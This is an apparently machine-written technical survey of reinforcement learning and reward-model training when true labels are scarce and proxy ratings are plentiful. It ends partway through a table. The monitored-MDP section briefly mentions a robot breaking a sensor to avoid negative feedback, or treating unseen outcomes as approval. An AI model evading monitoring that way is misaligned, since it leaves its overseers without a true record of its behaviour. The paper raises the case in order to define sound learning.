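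Taking the maximum in the Bellman equation adds another error. Suppose two actions are equally good, and the learner's estimate of each is unbiased with a typical error of 2.7 points, as with the corrected entries above. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the higher estimate will on average be 0.56 × 2.7 ≈ 1.5 points too high. With ten equally good actions, the average excess is about 4.2 points. The learner then passes this excess back to earlier states, where it again picks the highest estimate. In a long task with two equally good actions in every state, random errors of 0.01 in the reward estimates can inflate the values by 0.0056/(1 − 0.99) = 0.56.

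The guarantee for corrected rewards therefore holds when the company evaluates a fixed policy, but not when the learner also picks the best action. Their high variance makes this upward bias worse. One remedy is to split the labelled episodes in two, choose the action with one half and estimate its value with the other. The errors in the second half had no influence on the choice, so they don't favour the chosen action. But each half has only half the labels, so the choice becomes noisier.

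### Treatment decisions from partly labelled records

Sonabend-W, Laha and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-Supervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning and Value Estimation for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, adapted Q-learning to the partly reviewed health records described earlier. A doctor chooses between two treatments, sees how the patient responds, and chooses again. The method works backwards, first fitting a regression that predicts the final outcome from the patient's history and the second treatment. It then adds the value of the best second treatment to the first outcome, and fits another regression to that sum to evaluate the first treatment.

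The first outcome is both a reward and part of the patient's history at the second decision, so for most patients the second regression is missing an input as well as its result. Fitting a regression uses the squares and products of its variables, and squaring a predicted outcome doesn't give the outcome's average square. For example, if a yes-or-no outcome has a 60% chance of being 1, its square is 0.6 on average, but the square of the prediction is 0.36. Sonabend-W and colleagues therefore predict the square of the first outcome, and its product with the second, separately from the outcomes themselves.

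The method has three steps:

1. A flexible model predicts the missing quantities from everything on record, including the proxies.
2. A refitting step adjusts these predictions until their errors on the labelled patients average zero and are uncorrelated with the regression's other inputs.
3. The regressions then run on the unlabelled patients with the adjusted predictions filled in.

The second step protects the estimate when the prediction model is wrong. For example, in a regression with one input x and no intercept, the slope is E[xY]/E[x²]. Every patient has an x, so the only missing part is E[xY]. If the adjusted prediction Ŷ satisfies E[x(Y − Ŷ)] = 0, then E[xŶ] equals E[xY] and the slope is right, however poor the individual predictions are. With a useless prediction model, the result is about the same as using the labels alone, while a good model keeps the residuals small and therefore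 the variance small.

Sonabend-W and colleagues proved that, for large samples, the variance is never higher than with labels alone. The proof requires randomly chosen labels, far more unlabelled than labelled patients, and some conditions on the refitting. The analysis of the first decision also assumes that no patient would do equally well on either second treatment, because confidence intervals become unreliable when the maximum is taken over two equal values.

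They tested the method on simulated data with 135 labelled and 1,272 unlabelled patients. For the coefficients that decide which treatment is better, using only the labelled patients gave standard errors 1.57 to 1.71 times as large as the method's. Adding the unlabelled patients therefore improved precision as much as having 2.5 to 2.9 times as many labelled patients would. With 500 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled patients, this factor was 3.0 to 3.5. The gain was about the same, and the bias stayed negligible, when the simulated outcomes included a strongly curved effect that both the regressions and the prediction model missed.

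The guarantee failed for at least one coefficient in a small sample. In a simulation built to resemble hospital records, with 135 labels and 50 coefficients to estimate, the coefficient on the first outcome had a standard error of 0.15, compared with 0.10 from labels alone. This coefficient depends most on predicted squares and products, so errors in those predictions probably increased its standard error.

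Sonabend-W and colleagues then applied the method to patients with inflammatory bowel disease who received infliximab or adalimumab. Reviewers had read the charts of 135 patients to see whether they responded at 6 and 12 months, and another 1,272 had no reviewed outcome. The method's standard errors were at most about half those from the labeled patients alone. It detected, for example, that younger patients responded better to adalimumab as a first treatment, which the labeled patients alone could not show.

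The estimated value of the whole treatment rule was 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 2 responses, with a standard error of 0.40. For the rule learned from labels alone, it was 0.85, with a standard error of 0.49. These estimates are too uncertain to show which rule is better. The method evaluates a new rule by giving extra weight to patients whose doctors happened to follow it, and there may be few of them. Only 27 patients switched from infliximab to adalimumab, so a random 135 of the 1,407 charts would include about three of them.

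### When the cheap signal is a simulated episode

A learner may also have a shortage of real episodes and a simulator that produces unlimited imitations of them. Mistakes about what happens next can be more costly than mistakes about rewards. Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, cite a bound on the resulting value error:

average value error ≤ γ R_max D/(1 − γ)²

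R_max is the largest possible reward per step, and D measures how far the simulator's next-state probabilities are from the real ones. The denominator is squared because a wrong transition can affect all the rewards that follow, and one can occur at every step. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a simulator that moves 0.5% of the probability to wrong states has D = 0.01. The bound is then 99, which guarantees almost nothing because values range from 0 to 100.

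Hemo and colleagues therefore use the simulator only to reduce variance. For each real step, they reset the simulator to the same state, take the same action and record the simulated next state. They compute the learning update from the real next state and subtract λ times the update from the simulated one. Then they add back λ times the average update over many simulated steps, weighted to match how often each state-action pair occurs in reality. This is the corrected average, with simulated updates in place of the ratings.

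If the weights are right, the expected update is the same as with real data alone for every λ. With unlimited simulation, its variance is

[ Var(g − λh) + σ_T² ]/n

where n is the number of real steps, g is the average real update for a given state and action, h is the simulator's version of it, and σ_T² comes from the randomness of the real next state. A good simulator can cancel most of the first term. It can't reduce the second, because a simulated next state carries no information about which way chance went in reality.

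In the tests, the "real" environment was a second simulation that differed from the simulator in physical settings such as gravity or friction. For a humanoid figure, the method estimated values more accurately than real data alone at every sample size. With very few real steps, simply mixing real and simulated data was even more accurate, because its lower variance outweighed its bias. Beyond about 2,000 real steps, the mixture stopped improving and the corrected method became the most accurate.

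The learned policies benefited less consistently. For two walking robots, the corrected method performed about as well as the other methods when the simulator was slightly or moderately wrong. When the simulator was badly wrong, the corrected method was clearly the best for one robot and tied with another method for best on the other robot.

The real and simulated environments always shared a known reward function, so the method alone doesn't supply missing scores. It also needs a simulator that can restart from any real state. On the help line, hidden traits such as a caller's impatience again make this difficult.

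Simulated episodes can also help judge a policy before anyone uses it. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) constructs confidence intervals for the value of a new policy when all the real data came from an old one. In its main method, DR-PPI, a generative model learns from half of the real episodes and simulates the new policy. The correction, calculated from the other half, is the average difference between real and simulated returns from the same starting states. The halves then swap roles, as in cross-fitting.

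The old policy produced the real returns, so each return must be weighted by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. If an episode has five recorded actions and the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of them, its return has a weight of 2⁵ = 32. A few such episodes can dominate the estimate.

Mandyam and colleagues compared DR-PPI with a method that used only the weighted real returns and one that pooled real and simulated episodes without correction. The table gives the widths of the 95% intervals. None of the intervals from the pooled method contained the true value.

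| Task | True value | Real data only | Pooled, uncorrected | DR-PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory control | −429 | 1,982 | 50 | 1,918 |
| Sepsis treatment (simulated) | −0.56 | 1.48 | 0.007 | 1.19 |
| Running robot (simulated) | 1,976 | 272 | 142 | 282 |
| Potassium dosing (hospital records) | 0.75 | 1.09 | 0.007 | 1.19 |

In repeated trials, the DR-PPI intervals contained the true value 96% to 98% of the time. But they were clearly narrower than the intervals from real data only in the sepsis task, and even there the interval's width was twice the value. Mandyam and colleagues suggest computing both intervals and using the narrower one. This can lower coverage below 95%, because an interval that is narrow by chance is more likely to miss the true value.

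A second method, CP-Gen, applies to a single starting state, such as patients at the same stage of a disease. It pairs each real episode with simulated ones from the same start and sets the interval from the spread of the differences in return. In the potassium task its interval was 0.13 wide, compared with 1.00 for an earlier method, and in repeated trials it contained the true value 94% of the time.

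Both methods depend on knowing the probability with which the old policy chose each action. In the inventory task, the old policy chose each of 11 actions with a probability of about 9%. When Mandyam and colleagues introduced an error of one percentage point into most of these probabilities, coverage fell to 90% for DR-PPI and 84% for CP-Gen. A company can avoid this error by logging each action's probability when the operator takes the action.

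## Choosing which episodes to score

So far, the expert has used the 200 scores on calls picked at random. The company can often learn more from the same number of scores by choosing which calls to score, but the right choice depends on what it wants the scores for. A call that helps estimate the current policy's average may not show how to improve that policy.

### Labels for estimating an average

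With λ = 1, nearly all the error in the corrected estimate comes from the residuals, because the company knows the average rating almost exactly. Suppose half of the calls concern simple faults, where the residuals have a standard deviation of 4 points, and half concern complicated faults, where it is 12. (Together these give about the 8.9 points measured earlier.) The company estimates the average residual in each half and averages the two results. With n₁ labels on simple calls and n₂ on complicated ones, the variance is

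Var = ¼ × 4²/n₁ + ¼ × 12²/n₂

Splitting 200 labels evenly between simple and complicated calls gives 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40. Using 50 labels for the simple calls and 150 for the complicated ones gives 0.08 + 0.24 = 0.32. With an even split, the company would need 250 labels to reach 0.32.

At the even split, one more label on a complicated call reduces the variance nine times as much as one more on a simple call. It pays to move labels until the two reductions are equal. This happens when each group's number of labels is proportional to its share of the calls, W, times its residual standard deviation, S. Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation:

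n_g ∝ W_g S_g, which gives Var = (Σ W_g S_g)²/n

Here that is (2 + 6)²/200 = 0.32. If the standard deviations were equal, the rule would divide the labels in proportion to group size and save nothing.

The company doesn't know the standard deviations in advance, but a rough idea is enough. A split of 70 simple calls and 130 complicated ones still gives 0.33, and 20 labels from each group would typically put each standard deviation within about 16% of its true value. Giving more labels to the wrong group is much worse, because 150 simple calls and 50 complicated ones give 0.75. The spread of the true scores is a poor guide, because calls whose true scores vary widely need few labels if the ratings predict that variation well.

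### Why the probabilities must be on record

Under the best split, a simple call has a 1% chance of being labeled and a complicated one a 3% chance. An estimate for all calls has to weight each label by the inverse of that probability, as with the technician calls earlier. The company can work out the two probabilities afterwards if it has kept a list of the groups. This is harder when a program chooses each call based on the scores so far, because the probability of the 150th choice then depends on the previous 149 scores, which calls remained, and the program's predictions at that moment. If nobody logged that probability, it may be impossible to reconstruct.

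Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, combined adaptive selection of this kind with the corrected estimate. Their aim is to measure a model's average error on a pool of N test items when there is money for only M true labels. A cheap predictor labels every item, which gives a proxy for the model's error on each. The program draws items one at a time and gives the m-th one the weight

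v_m = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [ 1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1 ]

where q_m is the probability with which it drew that item from those remaining. An item drawn with the same chance as every other has a weight of 1. For the first of 200 labels from 10,000 items, the weight is 0.35 if the item had three times that chance, and 1.98 if it had half. With these weights the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however poor the program's predictions are, provided that every remaining item has some chance at each draw. A program that always picked the item it was least sure of would break this condition.

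The best probabilities for the next draw are proportional to the size of

error − λ (proxy error − average proxy error)

The program can't know this value before it sees the label, so a second model predicts it. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also add the same small chance of selection to every item. On the help line, these values would be around 70, give or take 8, so every call would get nearly the same probability. The company should subtract 70 from each true score before applying the rule, so that the labels go to the calls whose scores are hardest to predict, and add it back at the end.

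In tests with 500 labels on four tabular and two image datasets, the method usually had a lower median squared error than random labelling, active selection without the proxy, or a method that fills in the missing errors with predictions. The filling-in method is biased, but it sometimes did better when there were very few labels. On one image dataset, the version with λ = 1 did about as well as random labelling. Active selection without the proxy did worse than random labelling on both image datasets, probably because the second model predicted the errors badly and the weights then added variance. Subtracting the proxy made the estimate less sensitive to bad predictions because it left smaller values to weight.

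### Paying for each label while learning

A label is useful to a learner that is still choosing its actions only if it might change what the learner does. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) studied a learner that decides, for each action, whether to observe the reward. The learner tries to maximize its total reward, including rewards it doesn't observe, minus a fixed amount c for each observation.

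The simplest version is a *bandit*, a problem with no changing state in which the learner picks one of a fixed set of options, called arms, in each round. The learner would have to consider every set of results it might see, and what it would do after each, to decide optimally whether to have a round scored. With K arms that either succeed or fail, and n rounds, the number of situations grows as n²ᴷ, because each arm has a count of successes and a count of failures. For 200 rounds, that is on the order of a billion situations with two arms and 10²³ with five.

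The usual shortcuts fail in this setting. An optimistic learner acts as if uncertain arms were known to be as good as they could plausibly be. Thompson sampling, another common method, draws one plausible version of the problem at random and acts as if it were true. Schulze and Evans (2018) pointed out in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that neither kind of learner ever chooses to observe the reward, because a learner that already knows the rewards has no reason to give up c to see them. Observing the reward at random times doesn't help a learner like the Q-learner of the last section either, because it finds that every action earns c less when it observes the reward, and so it learns to stop observing.

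Schulze and Evans tested their own method on a small case that shows when a label is worth its price. One arm succeeds 20% of the time and the other 80%, a success earns 1, and seeing a result costs 0.5. The learner starts with an estimate of 0.5 for both arms. Under its initial beliefs, one observed success raises an arm's estimate to 0.75 and one failure lowers it to 0.25. If it pays to see the first result, it will stay with that arm after a success and switch after a failure. Its expected reward in each later round is then

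½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.625

compared with 0.5 if it had not paid. The gain of 0.125 per round covers the price if more than four rounds follow. With 12 rounds in all, one label brings in 11 × 0.125 = 1.375 for a price of 0.5. A learner that looked only one round ahead would compare 0.125 with 0.5 and refuse.

Looking at one label at a time causes a second problem. If an arm has succeeded in 7 of 10 observed rounds and another in 3 of 10, no single result can change which looks better. One more label therefore appears to be worth nothing, although ten more might reverse the order. Krueger and colleagues' *mind-changing cost heuristic* allows for this by estimating how many labels in a row, m, it would take to bring the second-best arm level with the best. The learner pays if

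c × m < α × (expected loss from settling on the current best arm now)

where α is a constant that the designer sets. With c = 2, m = 30 and α = 1, the labels would cost 60. If settling now would lose an expected 0.02 points per round, the learner should pay with 5,000 rounds left (a loss of 100) but not with 2,000 (a loss of 40). Once it stops paying, it should never start again. It has the same information in the next round and less time in which to use it. In simulations over 10,000 rounds the heuristic never quite beat the best alternative, but it coped better than the others with both a low and a high price.

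When actions lead to new states, the learner also has to decide which states deserve labels. Krueger and colleagues compare the value of the policy it would follow if it knew the reward for action a in state s with the value of the policy it would follow otherwise. The average difference is the *value of information*, VOI, and sets the number of labels to buy:

N(s, a) = k × (episodes left) × VOI(s, a)/c

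The learner buys five labels when 1,000 episodes are left, the value is 0.05 points per episode, the price is 10 and k = 1. It buys none for a state that every policy passes through in the same way. For example, every call to the help line opens with the same greeting, so scoring the greeting can't help the learner choose between policies.

This rule did well in a corridor that forks only at the end, where just the last two states matter. On a simple chain of states, it earned more reward than rules that ignored these differences, but it requested so many labels that it did worse than they did once label penalties were subtracted. When the penalty per label was high, requesting none did remarkably well on the chain.

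Schulze and Evans instead had the learner simulate many possible futures, with and without payments, and choose the action with the best average result. A payment looks good only if the simulated learner uses what it observes, so they let it learn during each simulation. Even so, in the two-arm problem with 12 rounds, 200,000 simulations often failed to show that a label was worth buying. On 25 random problems with five states and three actions, the method averaged 60.2 points, compared with 55.7 for the crude rule of paying for the first few tries of every action and 48.5 for a version of the mind-changing heuristic. On a longer task, with 50 episodes of five steps, the crude rule did better, 42.9 points to 32.9, because the number of simulations stayed the same while the number of possible futures grew enormously.

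In both papers, the learner is assumed to decide whether to request a score when it acts, and the score arrives at once. The help line's expert takes a week to return a score but can go back to any recorded call. The company can therefore look at a call's rating and transcript before deciding whether it is worth the expert's time.

### A proxy that may rank the options wrongly

The learners above had no proxy. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, add one to a standard bandit algorithm called UCB, for upper confidence bound. In round t, UCB computes for each arm

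average reward so far + σ √(2 ln t / n)

where n is the number of times it has tried the arm and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. It then picks the arm with the highest total. An arm can come first because it has done well or because the learner has hardly tried it, and in the second case the new result makes the estimate more precise.

Their algorithm, MLA-UCB, replaces each arm's average reward with a corrected estimate. A large pool of earlier cases with only proxy values serves the same purpose as the unlabelled calls. The margin of uncertainty then shrinks to about √(1 − ρ²) times its original width, which is 0.8 times at the help line's correlation. The algorithm estimates λ and the variances as it runs, and widens the margin to allow for errors in those estimates.

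The proxy's bias cancels as before, but separately for each arm, so higher ratings alone would not lead MLA-UCB to choose the apologetic script. It uses the ratings only to check whether the calls scored under a script happened to be rated unusually high or low for that script. The pool must therefore come from the same distribution as the new cases. Ji and colleagues are thinking of predictions from users' characteristics, which a company can compute before it tries an option, but ratings don't exist until callers have experienced the script.

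The standard measure of success is *regret*, the total reward lost by not choosing the best arm every time. Ji and colleagues proved that if the proxy and the true reward are jointly normal, and the pool is large enough, the main term of the regret over T rounds is

Σ 2Δ ln T / ln( 1 + Δ²/(σ²(1 − ρ²)) )

The sum runs over the inferior arms, and Δ is how far each falls short of the best. For two scripts that differ by 1 point, with σ = 10 and T = 10,000 calls, this term is about 1,850 points without a proxy and about 1,190 with a proxy whose correlation is 0.6. A useless proxy leaves the term unchanged. No algorithm that does reasonably well on every such problem can improve on this term in the long run.

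One test involved choosing among three commercial language models on exam questions. The proxy was whether a free model, Llama 3.1 70B, answered the same questions correctly. This proxy is the same for all three models, so it contains no information about which is best. It does show whether a batch of questions was easy, and that was enough to reduce regret roughly in line with the proxy's average ρ² of 0.15. In a test on video recommendations, ρ² was 0.07 and the reduction was correspondingly small.

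MLA-UCB receives the true reward every time it pulls an arm, so it doesn't select which episodes to label. It reduces the number of episodes that use inferior arms. Using it on the help line would mean running a trial in which the expert scores every call.

### When seeing the reward depends on the learner's actions

In active reinforcement learning, a learner can always see the reward if it accepts a penalty for asking. Real supervision is often less reliable. Suppose an expert can score a call only if the caller has agreed to be recorded, and asking for consent annoys some callers. What the operator says then affects which calls the expert can score, and some kinds of caller may never agree.

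*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen et al., 2024) gives a general description of such problems. It extends the Markov decision process, the usual formal model of states, actions and rewards, by adding a second process, the *monitor*, with its own states, actions and penalties. At each step the monitor shows the learner either the true reward or nothing. In the paper's example, a household robot gets feedback from its owner or from sensors. If it spills water while the owner is out, the spill is just as bad as if the owner had seen it. The robot therefore has to maximize all rewards, seen and unseen, minus any penalties for monitoring. It should not treat missing feedback as approval or break a sensor to avoid negative feedback. It may also have to plan ahead to get feedback, for instance by trying new things when the owner is home.

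Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, show how optimism goes wrong in this setting. A robot stands near the left end of a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. It can see a coin's value only if it has first pressed a button, which gives a negative reward. An optimistic robot starts with the same high estimate for both coins, so it goes to the nearer one and skips the button, since pressing it would only reduce the total. Ordinarily, seeing a lower reward than expected would correct the estimate. Here the robot sees no reward, so its estimate stays high and it does the same thing in every later episode. The paper's remedy is to have the robot periodically seek out the state-action pair it has tried least, regardless of estimated value.

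That works if every reward is visible under some circumstances. If some rewards are never visible, exploration cannot reveal whether an action with a hidden reward is the best or the worst. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, therefore aim for the policy that would be best if every permanently hidden reward had the lowest possible value. The drawback is that the learner will settle for a good visible reward even if a hidden one is larger.

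A learner that assumed the worst from the start would never look for rewards that are merely hard to see. Their algorithm avoids this by alternating between two kinds of episode. In an *optimize* episode, it is optimistic about rewards it has seen at least once and assumes the worst about the others. In an *observe* episode, it ignores the task and looks for rewards it has never seen. After n failed attempts to see a reward, it treats the chance of success on the next attempt as at most

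1 − e^(−β/n)

With β = 3, this falls from 26% after 10 failures to 3% after 100, so the learner gradually gives up on rewards that may be invisible.

Kazemipour and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the policy's worst-case value is within ε of the best achievable in all but a limited number of steps. Apart from constants and logarithms, that number is

|S| |A| H / ( ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ p_min )

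where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and p_min is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. If rewards that were always visible become visible only 5% of the time, the bound is 20 times as large, and they show that a dependence of this kind is essentially unavoidable. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵ alone is ten billion, so the formula is more useful for showing what makes a problem hard than for planning a budget. In practice they let the number of observe episodes grow with the logarithm of the total. The algorithm beat the previous best method on 43 of 48 small test problems and matched it on the other five.

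A method that keeps a separate count for every state and action can't be used when there are too many to list. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, use a neural network as a reward model instead. Their simulated robot earns a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant. In the first test, it could see its rewards by turning on monitoring, which reduced its reward by 0.2 per step. A learner that recorded unseen rewards as zero kept using monitoring, because watering then appeared to earn 0.8 with monitoring and nothing without it. A learner that dropped steps with unseen rewards used monitoring whenever it watered. The learner with a reward model soon stopped using monitoring and came close to the best possible result. Dropping steps with unseen rewards was harmless when rewards were revealed at random, but here the robot's own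 choices determined which rewards it saw.

In the next test, the robot could see rewards only in the left half of a room. No learner can solve this problem under the strict definition, since the rewards on the right might be anything. The robot still watered plants about equally well in both halves, because the plants looked alike. Then Mohammedalamen and Bowling put cacti in the right half and subtracted a point each time the robot watered one. The robot had never seen that penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as the plants.

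As a safeguard, they trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. They repeatedly drew 10 of them and improved the policy according to the 5 that gave it the lowest value. The robot now met cacti in both halves and unfamiliar plants only on the right. With a single reward model, it watered one unfamiliar type about four times per episode. The cautious policy did so 80% less often, and it watered familiar plants in the right half 17% more often than before. This safeguard works only where the models disagree, so it fails if all 500 make the same mistake about a new plant.

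### Choosing which questions to check in training a reasoning model

Language models learn to solve mathematical problems by producing several answers to a question and receiving a reward for each correct one. To avoid needing someone to supply the correct answers, researchers can treat the model's most common answer as correct. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Self-Belief Misleads* that models trained this way improved at first and then rapidly got worse. The majority answers had been growing less accurate before the decline, as the models learned from their own mistakes. When the researchers removed the questions on which the majority answer was wrong, training remained stable.

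Correct answers are therefore most useful where they would change the lesson. The training method they use, GRPO, converts the rewards for a group of answers to the same question into advantages by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Wang and colleagues measure the value of a label by the *corrective advantage gap*, the distance between the advantages from the true answer and those from the majority answer:

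s = √( Σ (A_true − A_majority)² )

Suppose a model answers a question eight times, giving "12" five times and "15" three times. Under majority vote, each "12" has an advantage of +0.77 and each "15" has −1.29. If 15 is correct, the true advantages have the opposite signs, and the gap between the majority-vote and true advantages is 5.7. If the correct answer is 20, which the model never gave, every true advantage is zero and the gap is 2.8. If 12 is correct, the gap is zero, so obtaining the true label would not change the advantages.

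In a trial where the researchers already knew all the answers, correcting the questions with the largest gaps improved three models more than the other selection rules did. Training still collapsed when questions were selected at random or by how the answers were distributed.

In practice, a learner has to estimate the gap before it requests the true answer. The proposed method, CARE, estimates it with two small classifiers, using the model's internal activations, the lengths of its answers and how the answers are divided. The first classifier estimates how likely the majority answer is to be correct. CARE trains on the highest-scoring questions with their majority answers, giving less weight to those the classifier is less certain about. For the remaining questions, the second classifier predicts how many of the minority answers are correct, which determines the expected gap. CARE requests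 true answers for the questions with the largest expected gaps and discards the rest. It also uses these true answers to train the classifiers.

CARE labels only the top-ranked questions, so most questions have no chance of getting a label in a given round. The labels therefore can't be reweighted into an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy. A team that wants one has to set aside some labels for a random sample.

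With true answers for 20% of the questions, CARE consistently outperformed training on majority answers alone, both on math and logic problems and across several model sizes and families. It also closed much of the gap to training with true answers for every question. These gains may not carry over to tasks with no single correct answer to vote on, and Ye and Benton found that selection rules did not help in their experiments.

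## Training on a mixture of true and proxy labels

Once the company has the expert's scores, it can train a reward model on them or train the operator's policy directly. In either case, it has to decide how much each training step should depend on the 200 true scores and how much on the 9,800 ratings. One formula covers the options, which are to ignore the ratings, pool them with the true scores as if they were also true, or use the true scores to correct them fully or partly.

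### One gradient with two weights

Training lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how badly a model's predictions fit the labels. At each step, the program takes a small batch of examples and computes the *gradient*, which describes how the loss changes when each of the model's parameters increases slightly. It then moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A batch's gradient estimates the gradient over all calls, so it has a bias and a variance.

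ABC-Align, the method of Frankel and colleagues, combines three averages. On the labelled calls in the batch, the program computes the gradient once with the true scores (g_true) and once with the ratings (g_proxy). On the unlabelled calls it can use only the ratings (G_proxy). The combined gradient is

ĝ = a g_true + (1 − a − b) g_proxy + b G_proxy

The three weights add up to 1, and the two averages that use ratings have a total weight of 1 − a. If the ratings shift the gradient by B, the combined gradient is therefore off by (1 − a)B on average. The weight b only moves emphasis between labelled and unlabelled calls, so it changes the variance but not the bias. With n labelled and N unlabelled calls in the batch,

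MSE = (1 − a)²B² + [ a²σ² + (1 − a − b)²σ_f² + 2a(1 − a − b)C ]/n + b²σ_f²/N

where σ² and σ_f² are the variances of a single call's gradient with the true score and with the rating, and C is their covariance.

The simplest reward model predicts the same number m for every call. With the loss ½(m − score)², a call's gradient is m − score, so estimating the gradient amounts to estimating the average score. The help line's figures then apply directly, with σ² and σ_f² equal to 100, C equal to 60 and B of size 2. The table uses batches of 16 labelled and 128 unlabelled calls, the sizes that Frankel and colleagues used for reward models. PP-SSL, a 2025 method, keeps a at 1 and tunes b during training.

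| Method | a | b | Bias | Variance | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Ratings only | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.78 | 4.78 |
| Pool everything | 0.11 | 0.89 | 1.78 | 0.69 | 3.85 |
| Doubly robust, fixed b | 1 | 0.89 | 0 | 5.14 | 5.14 |
| PP-SSL with the best b | 1 | 0.53 | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| ABC-Align with the best a and b | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.54 | 2.44 |

The best value of *a* comes from the same formula as the bias-accepting weight for an average. That weight was 0.93 for the average over 200 labels, where accepting bias hardly helped. Here the best *a* is 0.53 because a batch contains only 16 true scores, so there is much more variance to remove.

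The weights that are best for a single step can produce a worse model over many steps than training without the ratings, because noise from one batch partly cancels noise from the next, while the bias pulls the same way every time. Suppose the company keeps a = 0.53 and b = 0.70 and trains in small steps until the noise from drawing batches has averaged out. Its prediction settles about 0.95 points from the truth on average, with a typical error of 1.0 point. The typical error would have been 0.71 points with the 200 true scores alone and 0.57 with the fully corrected gradient. The problem is smaller in short training runs, because much of the batch noise remains when they end.

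The convergence theorem for ABC-Align contains the same persistent bias. To remove it, Frankel and colleagues propose keeping a running average of the gap between g_proxy and g_true and subtracting (1 − a) times that average from each gradient. They prove that the bias then fades away, assuming every batch contains fresh labels. With a fixed set of 200 labels, the running average can only approach the gap on those 200 calls. The method then becomes the ordinary corrected gradient with weight b, and the variance floor returns.

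### Tuning the weights during training

B, C and the two variances are unknown, and they change as the model learns. PP-SSL avoids estimating them by adjusting b to make the combined gradient as short as possible. When a is fixed at 1, the average gradient is the same for every b, so changing b can reduce the combined gradient's expected squared length only by lowering its variance.

This shortcut fails once a can vary. Suppose the true gradient is 10 and the ratings shift it by −4. With a = 0 the combined gradient averages 6, and its squared length falls from 100 to 36, although the estimate has become worse. ABC-Align therefore minimizes a corrected quantity:

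‖ĝ‖² − 2(1 − a)H

H is the product of the true gradient and the shift, which here is 10 × (−4) = −40. At a = 0, the corrected quantity is 36 + 80 = 116, which equals the constant 100 plus the squared error of 16.

To estimate H, the program splits the labelled batch in two. It measures the true gradient on one half and the shift on the other, multiplies them, and repeats with the halves swapped. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they don't bias the product. Training starts with a = 1 and b = 0, and after each step the program moves both weights slightly in the direction that lowers the corrected quantity. Over T steps, the average error exceeds that of the best fixed pair of weights by an amount that shrinks like 1/√T. In the experiments, Frankel and colleagues also smoothed the estimates of H over time, which reduces noise but weakens this guarantee.

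### Tests with artificial mistakes

The first test had 50 true labels and 5,000 proxy labels. Each label said which of two items had the higher reward, and the reward was a weighted sum of 20 features. The proxy used the true weights plus a random vector of length 0 to 1. When the vector's length was at most 0.4, ABC-Align nearly matched training on the proxy alone and did better than training on the true labels alone, PP-SSL or the doubly robust gradient. Most of the gain was on pairs with similar rewards. As the proxy got worse, ABC-Align's accuracy declined gradually.

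Even the worst proxy in this test was a good one. The true weight vector typically has length √20 ≈ 4.5, so adding a vector of length 1 turns it by at most about 13 degrees. The proxy then picks the wrong item in only about 7% of pairs. The test shows that partial correction can exploit a good proxy, but it provides little evidence about bad ones.

For a more realistic test, Frankel and colleagues trained reward models on about 78,000 pairs of chatbot answers. They kept the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fixed and trained only a final layer that turns its internal features into a score. They left the human preference intact on 1%, 5% or 10% of the pairs and flipped each of the others with a probability of 5%, 10% or 20%. With 1% true labels and 20% flips, ABC-Align picked the preferred answer in 77% of held-out pairs, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for labels only. It was the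 most accurate method in all nine combinations of these settings. With 5% true labels and 10% flips, it also led on two outside benchmarks, by 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points.

The paper calls randomly flipped labels unbiased because they err equally in both directions. They do preserve the order of preference, but not its strength. If a share p of people prefer answer A, flipping with probability ρ changes that share to

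p′ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p

Flipping 20% of the labels lowers a 90% preference probability to 74%. A reward model that fits these labels should learn a reward gap of ln(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05 instead of ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20. The flips also shift the gradient, which for each pair is proportional to the predicted probability minus the label, so the bias B isn't zero in this test. A method that accepts this kind of bias loses little here, because accuracy measures only whether the model scores the right answer higher. The bias would matter more if someone trained a policy on the reward model and had to balance its shrunken rewards against a fixed penalty for changing the policy.

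Pooling did worse than PP-SSL at a 20% flip rate, although by this reasoning it should also have done well. For closely matched answers, a label with a 20% chance of a flip carries about (1 − 0.4)² = 36% of the information in a clean one, so 77,000 such labels should contain far more information than 780 clean ones. Pooling's bias alone probably doesn't explain the result. The training setup, such as the step size or the number of steps, may have put it at a disadvantage.

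A comparison with fixed weights, at 5% true labels and 10% flips, suggests that much of ABC-Align's lead came from a weakness in its rival. PP-SSL reached 64% when it tuned b itself, but about 67% with the best fixed b. ABC-Align reached about 68% with its own tuning. The best result, about 69%, came from fixing a near 0.2 and b near 0.8. Those weights add up to 1, so g_proxy drops out of the formula and no correction remains. A team could get the same effect by pooling the two kinds of label and choosing their relative weight on held-out true labels. (These accuracies are lower than the 77% and 70% from the harder setting with fewer true labels and more flips, a discrepancy that the paper leaves unexplained, so accuracies from the two experiments aren't directly comparable.)

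### Teachers with real biases

In another test, other reward models (the teachers) supplied the proxy labels, and their mistakes were concentrated on features such as length and formatting. True labels made up 5% of the data. The second column gives the share of held-out pairs on which the teacher agreed with people.

| Teacher | Agreement with people | Labels only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
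|---|---|---|---|---|---|
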